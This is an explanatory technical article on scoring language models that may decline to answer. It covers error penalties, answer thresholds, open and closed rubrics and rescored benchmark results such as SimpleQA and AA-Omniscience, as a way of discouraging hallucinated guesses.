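# Scoring Language Models That May Decline to Answer, and Pricing the Compute They Spend First

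## Why a test should let a model decline to answer

In selective question answering, a system may decline some questions, and evaluators judge both what it answers and what it declines. The idea goes back to work on pattern recognition in the 1950s. It has become important for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent and specific answers that are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

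A person who does not know the date would normally say so. Most tests of language models do not reward this, because they count only correct answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, just as a mistake does.

### Terms

Suppose a model takes a 100-question quiz. It answers 45 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 40.

- An abstention is a reply that declines to answer because the model is unsure. The quiz produced 40 of them.
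- Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 60%.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the questions answered: 15 out of 60, or 25%. (Ordinary accuracy is 45%, since it divides by all 100 questions.)
- A confidence score is any number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct. A model might attach 0.9 to "Paris" as the capital of France and 0.3 to a guess at the population of a village.
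- Calibration is the property that answers given confidence *p* are correct a fraction *p* of the time. If a calibrated model attaches 0.9 to twenty answers, about eighteen of them are right.
- Test-time compute is computation spent while answering. Evaluators usually count it in reasoning tokens, the word fragments that a model writes while working towards an answer. A model that spends 8,000 tokens on a problem instead of 500 uses sixteen times as much.

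Coverage and selective risk need to appear together, because a system that answers only the easiest question on the quiz will probably have a selective risk of zero but be useless. A system can also rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every confidence score, for example, keeps the answers in the same order, so the system can still release its best 60, but an answer marked 0.45 is now right about 90% of the time.

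Abstention in this sense excludes refusals on safety grounds, although much of the literature groups the two together. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, whether the reason lies in the query (which may be ambiguous or unanswerable), the limits of the model's knowledge, or human values. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be highly confident of the right answer, and it should still decline however small the penalty for errors. But if a model declines an obscure history question because its answer would probably be wrong, it should answer once that penalty is low enough. An evaluator who counts both as "declined" could mistake an overcautious safety filter for a model that predicts its own errors well.

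### How accuracy rewards guessing

Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. Guessing is a weakly dominant strategy because a wrong guess scores the same as a blank and a right one scores more.

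OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, illustrates this with a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses on 1,000 such questions would average about 2.7 correct answers and 997 wrong ones. It would then rank above a model that wrote "I don't know" every time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under a binary grader, which awards only zeros and ones and gives every abstention zero. Whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, at least one reply has some chance of earning the point, and an abstention has none. The proof is trivial, as they say, but the result is very general. It covers models that can search the web, for example, because a search sometimes turns up nothing conclusive, and a wrong guess then still scores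 no worse than an abstention.

How common is this kind of grading? Kalai and colleagues went through ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give "I don't know" no credit at all. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and even there they thought the rubric might place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that developers tune models to do well on such benchmarks and so end up with models that guess. The arithmetic of the scores is beyond dispute. That the scores are a main reason why hallucinations persist is a further, empirical claim about how developers train their models, and the 2025 paper supports it mainly by reasoning about incentives. (The same researchers returned to it, with an experiment, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in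 *Nature*.)

Examiners of human students faced this problem long ago. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that deduct marks for wrong answers or give partial credit for blanks, or once did, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. In many uses of language models, a wrong answer can do harm. Plain accuracy is still a sensible score where it can't, for instance where a program checks every answer before anyone relies on it.

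### Two models on SimpleQA

In September 2025, OpenAI published results that show how much an accuracy score can leave out. They compare two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that each have one right answer. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are derived from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
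|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors free | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point lost per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it also gave 49 more wrong answers per hundred questions. If the test deducts one point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 47 points higher. The two models tie when the penalty is about 0.04 of a point, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher with any larger penalty.

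Both scores in the last row are negative, so at a one-point penalty either model would have done better by answering nothing. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer. But the penalty was applied after the test, and a model told about the penalty beforehand might have declined more often. The comparison is also between two different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of guessing. These figures don't show how many of gpt-5-thinking-mini's 52 abstentions would have been correct answers if it had been forced to guess.

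These results are from 2025, and the models tested have since had successors. Even then, OpenAI noted that some models scored close to 100% on tests as simple as SimpleQA. The same difficulty arises on harder tests and in ordinary use, where a model cannot determine the answer to some questions.

### From Chow's reject rule to question answering

The engineer C. K. Chow first studied the problem in 1957, for machines that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the penalty for a rejection. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should classify only when it is at least 80% sure. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) added a general relation between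 errors and rejections, and showed that one can calculate an optimal system's error rate from how its rejections vary with the threshold.

Chow's solution assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known, which they rarely are. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve when it has to learn from examples. They adopted the term "selective classification" and split the system into a classifier, which produces an answer, and a selection function, which determines whether to release it. They defined coverage and risk for the pair and studied the trade-off between them, including the case where the system must never err. If one of a finite set of candidate classifiers is perfect, the system can avoid errors by answering only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree, and the share of inputs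 it has to reject shrinks as the data grow. With an infinite set of candidates, ensuring zero errors can require rejecting every input, and El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed such a case even for simple linear classifiers.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep neural networks, the kind of model that modern AI uses. They doubted that people can set sensible penalties for errors and rejections in many applications, such as an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, so they let the user choose a target error rate instead. Their algorithm takes a trained network and a confidence score, here the network's highest output for any class, and uses labelled examples to find a confidence threshold that meets the target with high probability. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, it guaranteed an error rate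 of 2% with probability 99.9% while still answering for almost 60% of the test images, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples.

A user can set a penalty for rejection, a target error rate or a minimum coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy. The best system finds the prediction with the lowest expected loss and outputs it if that loss is below a cutoff, deciding some borderline cases at random. The choice among the formulations therefore depends mostly on which number the user can specify.

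SQuAD 2.0 brought abstention to mainstream tests of reading comprehension. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question came with a paragraph that contained the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer, each written so that something in the text looked like a plausible answer. The best system they tried scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 89.5 for humans. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because nearly half of the test questions had no answer. On a question that had an answer, a wrong reply and an abstention both scored zero, so a system that was sure an answer existed had no incentive to abstain.

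SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a system can recognise when a question can't be answered from the paragraph it is given. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) wanted a system to abstain whenever its own answer would be wrong, even if a better system could have answered. They also didn't assume that test questions would resemble the training data, so they trained their model on the original SQuAD and tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset. The model's probabilities did not reliably show when it should abstain, because it was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions.

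As a remedy, they trained a second, small model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the first model's answer was right. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities, and its training examples included some from a third dataset that was not used in the test. With accuracy on the answered questions held at 80%, the system could answer 56.1% of questions, compared with 48.2% when it relied on the first model's probabilities. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on the third dataset. A perfect ranking of the same model's answers would have reached 74.9%, so better confidence scores alone could still have raised the share considerably.

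### Whether to answer, and how long to think

The systems in these studies produced little more than an answer and a score, so the only choice was whether to release the answer. Newer "reasoning" models can write thousands of tokens before answering, and on hard problems the extra work often helps. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, point out that such a system must keep choosing between declining and using more compute to look for a solution. They scored models with penalties for wrong answers but not for compute use, and acknowledged that this omission could encourage higher energy consumption.

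When a test penalizes both errors and compute, an evaluator has to judge the model's decisions about whether to answer and how long to think first. Whether to answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on the penalty for a mistake. How long to think depends on how much the outcome is likely to improve with further thinking and on the penalty for the extra compute.

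## Setting the value of right answers, errors and abstentions

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, since it leaves open how sure a model should be before it answers. To set that threshold, an evaluator has to assign a number to each outcome.

### The decision rule

The simplest scale gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. *L* is the error penalty. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. The model then gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*, so answering is worth, on average,

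*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Abstaining is worth 0, so answering pays when this expression is at least 0. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) ≥ *L*, and therefore

*p* ≥ *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, *t*, which is 3/4 when *L* = 3. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is then worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is worth −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are worth the same.

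| Error penalty *L* | Answer threshold *t* | Name | Average value of an answer with *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Exam odds | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Jeopardy odds | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | | 0 |
| 20 | 0.952 | High-Stakes odds | −1.1 |

The names come from Jurayj and colleagues. Exam odds are ordinary accuracy scoring. Jeopardy odds are named after the last round of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where players bet on their own answers. At High-Stakes odds, they wrote, a model should answer only if it is "absolutely certain". The scoring rule sets the threshold slightly lower, at 95.2% confidence, or 20 right answers for every wrong one.

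Anyone who copies these values from the literature should check them against the formula. OpenAI's 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. The preprint's own formula, *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 3, which is the value in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 67%, so a model that obeyed an instruction to answer only above 75% would lose points by withholding answers that were 70% likely to be right.

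The threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens out. Increasing *L* from 0 to 1 raises it by 50 percentage points, while increasing *L* from 9 to 20 raises it by about 5. The threshold does not depend on how hard the questions are. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, points out that rewards of +1, −1 and 0 fix it at 0.5 whatever the difficulty. This is desirable for a test because harder questions lower *p*, so a model that follows the rule will abstain more often on them without any change in the scoring.

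Some other single-number scores don't have this property. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, describes an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. It then suggests an error penalty as a metric without a loophole. The loophole in the F-score is that a guess can raise it even when the guess is probably wrong. The F-score equals twice the share of right answers divided by one plus the coverage, so one more guess raises it whenever the guess's chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess that is more than 15% likely to be right. This threshold is lower for weaker models and never exceeds 50%. With an error penalty, the evaluator sets one threshold for every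 model.

The rule assumes that the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. Suppose that *L* = 3 and a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that their own scoring rule likewise provides an incentive but cannot ensure that a model estimates its chance of success accurately.

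### When declining has a value of its own

So far an abstention has been worth nothing. Let it be worth *a* points instead, where *a* may be positive or negative. Answering now pays when *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) is at least *a*, which gives

*t* = (*a* + *L*)/(1 + *L*).

A negative *a* represents the inconvenience to a user who gets no answer and may have to search elsewhere or wait for a colleague. If *L* = 3 and *a* = −0.5, the threshold is 2.5/4 = 0.625, rather than the 0.75 that applies when *a* = 0. An answer with a 70% chance of being right still loses 0.2 points on average, but declining loses 0.5. Once declining loses as many points as an error, the threshold reaches zero and the model should always answer. If an abstention earned a full point, answering could never score higher.

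*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15,000 questions, deducts 2 points when a model declines a question that has an answer, because the user may then turn to customer support or another system. It awards a point for declining a question that has no answer. The abstention penalty is heavy enough to lower the threshold to 25% for an answerable question with *L* = 3. To check how much the choice of penalty mattered, Lei and colleagues kept the replies of 20 models fixed and varied it from 0 to 64. The ranking barely changed between 0.5 and 4, changed more at 8, and changed substantially from 16 onward, as high penalties favoured the models that attempted more questions.

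Competition can also lower the value of abstaining. IBM's Watson, a computer system built to play *Jeopardy!*, had to decide on each clue whether to press the buzzer. A right response adds the clue's value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so *L* = 1, and as *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) explains, a 50% threshold should maximize Watson's expected score. But if Watson didn't buzz, its opponents had a much better chance of gaining points. This makes *a* negative in the formula, and later simulations supported a threshold below 50% early in the game.

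The most general version lets all three payoffs vary. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the threshold, which he credits to Chow, as

*t* = (abstention payoff − error payoff)/(payoff for a right answer − error payoff).

Chow's reject rule is one case. With 0 for a right label, −1 for a wrong one and −0.2 for a rejection, the formula gives 0.8, the threshold in the earlier example. It also makes unfamiliar scoring schemes easy to compare. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), the prompts for a multiple-choice test offer 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −0.5, −1 or −2 for a wrong answer. Dividing everything by 4 gives values of *L* of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. Taken at face value, even the harshest of these scales encourages a model to give answers that are probably wrong. (The experimenters had removed the correct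 option from every question, so abstaining was always the best reply, but the scoring rule did not reveal this.)

A small penalty can still be useful on a multiple-choice test. With five options, a blind guess is right 20% of the time, so a penalty of *L* = 0.25 gives it an expected score of zero. This removes the gain from random guessing, but a model that can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing among the other four.

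### Error penalties and abstention rewards

An exam that gives part marks for a blank and no penalty for a wrong answer can create exactly the same incentives as one with negative marking, though it looks more generous. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, then answering has an expected score of *p*, so the model should answer when *p* is at least *t*. When *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), this is the same decision rule as before.

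Subtracting *t* from a score on the reward scale and dividing the result by 1 − *t* converts it to the penalty scale. A right answer stays at 1, an abstention goes from *t* to 0, and an error goes from 0 to −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −*L*. The conversion is the same for every reply, so it cannot change the ranking of the models. Terven and colleagues use a third scale with the same threshold, on which a right answer earns 1 − *t*, an error loses *t* and an abstention earns 0. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85. The average value of an answer on this scale is *p* − *t*.

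The table below gives the scores of gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong, 52% abstained) and o4-mini (24%, 75%, 1%) on all three scales, in points per 100 questions. The percentages are OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, and the threshold is 0.75.

| Scale | Right / abstain / wrong | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Gap | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 / 0 / −3 | −56 | −201 | 145 | 0 |
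| Abstention reward | 1 / 0.75 / 0 | 61 | 24.75 | 36.25 | 75 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 / 0 / −0.75 | −14 | −50.25 | 36.25 | 0 |

The gap is four times as large on the first scale as on the other two, although the replies are identical. Random variation in the scores grows by the same factor, so the larger gap is no stronger evidence that the models differ. Percentage comparisons are also meaningless here. On the reward scale, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores about two and a half times as high as o4-mini, but that ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero. A score of 61 on the reward scale is poor, because a system that answered nothing would get 75, but the scale makes this easy to overlook.

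The stretching gets stronger as the penalty rises. As *L* goes from 1 to 9, the gap between these two models grows from 47 points to 439 on the error-penalty scale, but only from 23.5 to 43.9 on the reward scale. An average over several values of *L* therefore depends mostly on the largest of them if the evaluator uses error penalties, and much less if the evaluator uses abstention rewards.

Kalai and colleagues chose abstention rewards for their 2026 experiment because the incentive is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a model should guess when it is more than 75% likely to be right. For reporting results, the error-penalty scale has the advantage that the always-abstain baseline, the score of a system that answers nothing, is 0 at every threshold. Terven and colleagues show that the average score on their scale equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*), so a system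 beats this baseline only if the share of its given answers that are right exceeds *t*. The error-penalty score is this score multiplied by 1 + *L*, so it has the same sign. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on about 46% of the questions it answered, so it would have beaten the baseline at any threshold below 46%, which corresponds to an *L* of about 0.85.

### Risk-aware and risk-averse

Risk-aware utility is a score that subtracts points for wrong answers, so the best policy depends on the stakes. Despite the similar name, it is different from risk aversion. With *L* = 3, an answer that has an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. A system that maximizes expected points has no preference between that gamble and a guaranteed 0.2 points, and economists call such a system risk-neutral. A risk-averse system would take the guaranteed points.

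Economists usually represent risk aversion with a curved utility function, in which each extra point gained adds less value and each extra point lost subtracts more. Suppose an agent values scoring *x* points on a question at 1 − e^(−*x*/2). Gaining 1 point is then worth 0.39, and losing 3 points is worth −3.48. The agent therefore weighs an error almost nine times as heavily as a right answer, although the test penalizes an error only three times as much as it rewards a right answer. As a result, the agent answers only when it is at least about 90% sure, rather than 75%.

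On a single question, this agent behaves just like a risk-neutral one that faces a penalty of nearly 9. It also looks much like a risk-neutral agent that underestimates its own accuracy. So an evaluator can't tell from abstentions alone why a model declines more often than the stated penalty warrants. Whatever the reason, the model loses an average of 0.2 points each time it withholds an answer that is 80% likely to be right. An evaluator who wants a more cautious model should raise *L* rather than rely on the model being averse to risk.

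The scoring rule also assumes that points measure what the evaluator cares about. Watson's designers wanted it to win the game, and a high expected score was only a means to that. The two aims roughly coincide early in the game, but near the end the best threshold for buzzing could differ greatly from the default. For example, a player who can't win without the current clue has little reason to withhold a doubtful answer. Most question-answering systems aren't trying to win a game, and when the losses from separate errors simply add up, it is reasonable to maximize average points.

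### Choosing the penalty

*L* is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. An evaluator can ask a user for that number directly, or ask how sure the system should be before it replies, expressed as a probability *t*, and calculate *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The most natural way to choose these values is by what errors cost in the application. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express these costs in dollars. Their price of error is the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake, and their price of abstention is the amount the user would pay to avoid one non-answer. They suggest that an error probably costs over $100 when a hospital uses a model to take medical notes, and perhaps $1 in an online shop's search engine. If a right answer costs nothing, the general formula gives a threshold of 1 minus the ratio of the price of abstention to the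 price of error. The argument for this approach is that the resulting score estimates what the system is worth to its users.

Their worked example, for medical diagnosis, shows how uncertain such prices are. They multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the probability that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit. They derive that probability from three rough inputs: two-thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error, a doctor faces one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, and one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. These imply one lawsuit for every 1,500 errors, and so a price of $333 per error, yet the text introduces the estimate as about $1,000. If passing a case to a human doctor costs $50, the threshold is 85% at $333 per error and 95% at $1,000, and *L* rises from about 5.7 to 19.

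Both figures also leave out most of the harm, because they include only what a lawsuit costs the doctor or hospital. A patient with an undetected cancer loses a great deal whether or not anyone sues. An evaluator who sets a value on errors has to decide whose losses to count, and must do so by judgment rather than by formula.

More broadly, the 2025 preprint argues that an ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but that setting one this way is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In the *Nature* paper's examples, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity limit of a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student revise. The harm from an error can differ even between two questions from the same user, so a single *L* is also an approximation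 within one application.

This objection is strong against a public benchmark that claims to measure harm, but weaker against a hospital choosing a system for one task. The hospital will set some threshold whether or not it estimates the costs, and a rough estimate is better than the zero cost implied by accuracy scoring. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the comparison over a range of prices when the true prices are uncertain, and note that the best model often stays the same over a wide range.

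A public leaderboard can use one penalty for everybody, which avoids having to set it for each user. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It set the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, to 1, equal to the reward for a right answer, so a score is positive only if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. This produces a single ranking that readers can follow without knowing decision theory. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. A system that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but add that no model came close to doing so, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

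Setting *L* = 1 suits only users who are content with answers that are barely more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues consider it arguably better than no penalty but not appropriate everywhere. It can also hide a real difference between models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is slightly lower, so the two models look almost equal at *L* = 1. But a user with a clearly lower penalty should prefer Mythos 5.1, and a user with a clearly higher one should prefer Mythos 5.

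The argument for reporting scores over a range of penalties is that the ranking of models can depend on the penalty. If a model's replies are fixed, its score is its share of right answers minus *L* times its share of wrong answers, where *L* is the penalty for an error. Plotted against *L*, this score is a straight line. Two such lines cross at most once, at the difference in right answers divided by the difference in wrong answers. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024 in this way. OpenAI's o1-preview (42.7% right, 48.1% wrong) came first at *L* = 1 and fifth at *L* = 2, while Claude 3 Sonnet (5.7% right, 19.3% wrong) rose from fourth to first. Their lines cross at *L* ≈ 1.3, so a modest disagreement about the penalty for errors can reverse their order. All eight models scored below zero at both penalties.

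Ravikumar concludes that benchmarks should publish results for a range of penalties, so that developers can read the ranking at the penalty that matches how harmful errors are in their own application. Because every sensible set of three payoffs reduces to a single threshold, varying *t* from 0 up to 1 covers all of them. Kalai and colleagues used four values, *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9. Jurayj and colleagues used three and conceded that these do not cover all real-world utilities.

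Using a range of penalties also has drawbacks. It may not produce the overall winner that people who rank models want. If the test states the penalty, the model must also be run again for each value of *L*, whereas rescoring old replies requires no new runs. The preprint argues that stating the penalty brings a large benefit in return, because a single model can then be best at every threshold, and grading is objective even if the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary or random.

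Very large penalties need particular care because a few errors can decide the result. Some of the prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) deduct 100 points for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Even at *L* = 20, a model that answers 1,000 questions and has a 96% chance of getting each one right should average 0.16 points per question, but the standard error of that average is 0.13. In a single run, this model could easily appear to do no better than abstaining.

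Mistakes in the answer key also distort scores more when the penalty for errors is high. Ravikumar cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, contain errors. If each of those errors caused the grader to reject a right answer, a model that knew everything and answered every question would score below zero at any penalty above about 14. Under High-Stakes odds, it would score higher by answering nothing. An evaluator who needs such a high threshold therefore needs a larger test and a cleaner answer key than accuracy scoring requires.

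For a purchasing decision, it makes sense to estimate *L* from the application and then test values several times higher and lower. For a public benchmark, a short range that includes 0 and 1 is more useful than any single value, because results at 0 can be compared with older accuracy scores, and results at 1 with the net scores that some developers already report. In both cases the evaluator should choose the values before seeing the results, since a small change in *L* can put a favoured model on top. Publishing the shares of right answers, errors and abstentions takes no extra work and lets readers who disagree with the chosen penalty apply their own.

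## Putting the questions and grading the replies

After choosing a penalty, the evaluator decides whether to tell the model about it. An open rubric is a question that states how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored, while a closed rubric omits this. For example, when asking for the year of a treaty under an open rubric with *L* = 3, the evaluator also tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 3 points.

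The evaluator must then classify every reply as correct, wrong or abstained, although many replies don't clearly fit any of these groups. Classification mistakes affect scores more when errors are penalized. Marking a right answer as wrong lowers a model's score by 1 point under accuracy scoring and by 1 + *L* points under an error penalty of *L*.

### An experiment with both rubrics

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* paper compared the two rubrics on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave in March 2026, lists the four models as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

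The experiment tested a deliberately simple way to reduce hallucinations. The system asks a model each question twice, then asks the same model whether the two responses agree. If they do, the system returns the first response; otherwise it replies "I don't know". A model that knows a date should give it both times, but an invented date tends to change. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai.

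Kalai and colleagues scored the results at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the study's code, describes how they collected the closed-rubric answers once and rescored them at each penalty. They stated the open rubric as partial credit for abstaining, at thresholds matching those penalties.

With the agreement check, the models abstained more and hallucinated less, but their accuracy fell. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, then on a second attempt repeats 45 of its right answers but only 20 of its wrong ones. The check would remove 30 wrong answers but also 5 right ones.

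| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Score at *L* = 0 | 50 | 45 |
| Score at *L* = 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Score at *L* = 3 | −100 | −15 |
| Score at *L* = 9 | −400 | −135 |

The check removes 30 errors and 5 right answers, so it changes the score by 30*L* − 5 points. It cannot raise accuracy, because it only replaces some answers with abstentions. A developer whose model is ranked by accuracy would therefore leave it out, even though in this example it raises the score at any penalty above one-sixth of a point.

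Under the open rubric, the models scored higher with the check than without it. Horokh and Rizzo conclude that open rubrics align incentives better than closed ones. But an open rubric, as Kalai and colleagues use it, both penalizes errors and tells the model about the penalty. In the example above, the check helps once errors are penalized, even though the model never learns the scoring rule. The benefit of the check therefore comes mainly from the penalty. All four models did abstain more often once they knew that abstaining would earn partial credit, but this doesn't show whether they abstained on the right questions or at the right threshold.

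At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below the always-abstain baseline. They gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one at a penalty of 3, and fewer than nine at a penalty of 9. SimpleQA consists of questions collected adversarially to elicit wrong answers, so these models are probably wrong less often in everyday use. Still, anyone who needed 75% confidence on questions like these would have done better with no answers.

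The check at least doubles the compute, and it cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently, like the 20 wrong answers that remain in the example.

### Reasons to keep the rule hidden

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine doesn't specify a 50-point penalty for a wrong answer. The chatbot therefore needs a default level of caution, perhaps adjusted for the apparent stakes of the question. The strongest reason to use a closed rubric is that it measures this default.

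In an example from Kalai's lecture, a mistake about someone's birthday is usually harmless, but it could be harmful if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. A nurse asking for the date would be far more likely to mention the hospital than to specify a threshold. An open rubric tests whether a model can act on a stated number, but a model could do that well and still fail to take the hospital into account.

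Closed rubrics are also cheap, since one set of replies can serve for every penalty.

The drawback of a closed rubric is that scores partly depend on whether the developer and the evaluator chose the same threshold. Suppose a developer tunes a model to answer whenever it is at least 50% sure. Scored at *L* = 3, the model loses points on average when it answers with between 50% and 75% confidence, although its confidence estimates may be accurate and it would have abstained if asked to. Even if the prompt omits the penalty, the developer can look it up for a well-known benchmark and train the model to suit it.

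The choice of rubric depends on what the result is for. A company that will deploy a product without changing its instructions should test it with a closed rubric. If the company can write its own standing instructions, it should include its threshold in them and test the product with those instructions, because the product will run with them. An open rubric is fairer for comparing different models' capabilities.

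### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, uses a prompt that ranks the outcomes but doesn't give the threshold for answering. The prompt instructs the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, because this is better than answering wrongly. The threshold is 50%, because the benchmark sets *L* = 1. Without this number, a cautious model might answer only when nearly certain, and so lose points by withholding answers that were probably right.

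The headline score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Partially correct answers and abstentions score zero. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of its remaining questions, and Grok 4 to 64%. That is about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and 39 for Grok 4, which gives them index scores of roughly −10 and 0.

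The best score has since risen from 4.8 to 54. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that runs the test, now lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Part of the rise may come from changes to the questions. In October 2026, the company announced a new version of the dataset (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It had removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

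Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. With an index of 46, it must have given wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, which leaves about 10% for abstentions and partial answers. Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the top three for accuracy, so it answered at most about 66% correctly, and with an index of 54 it was wrong on at most about 12%. It leads because it makes fewer errors, although it also gives fewer right answers. The difference matters more at higher penalties. At *L* = 3, Fable 5.1 would score about 2, hardly better than answering nothing, and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 30. (This assumes that the replies stay the same, which they might not if the prompt stated the higher penalty.)

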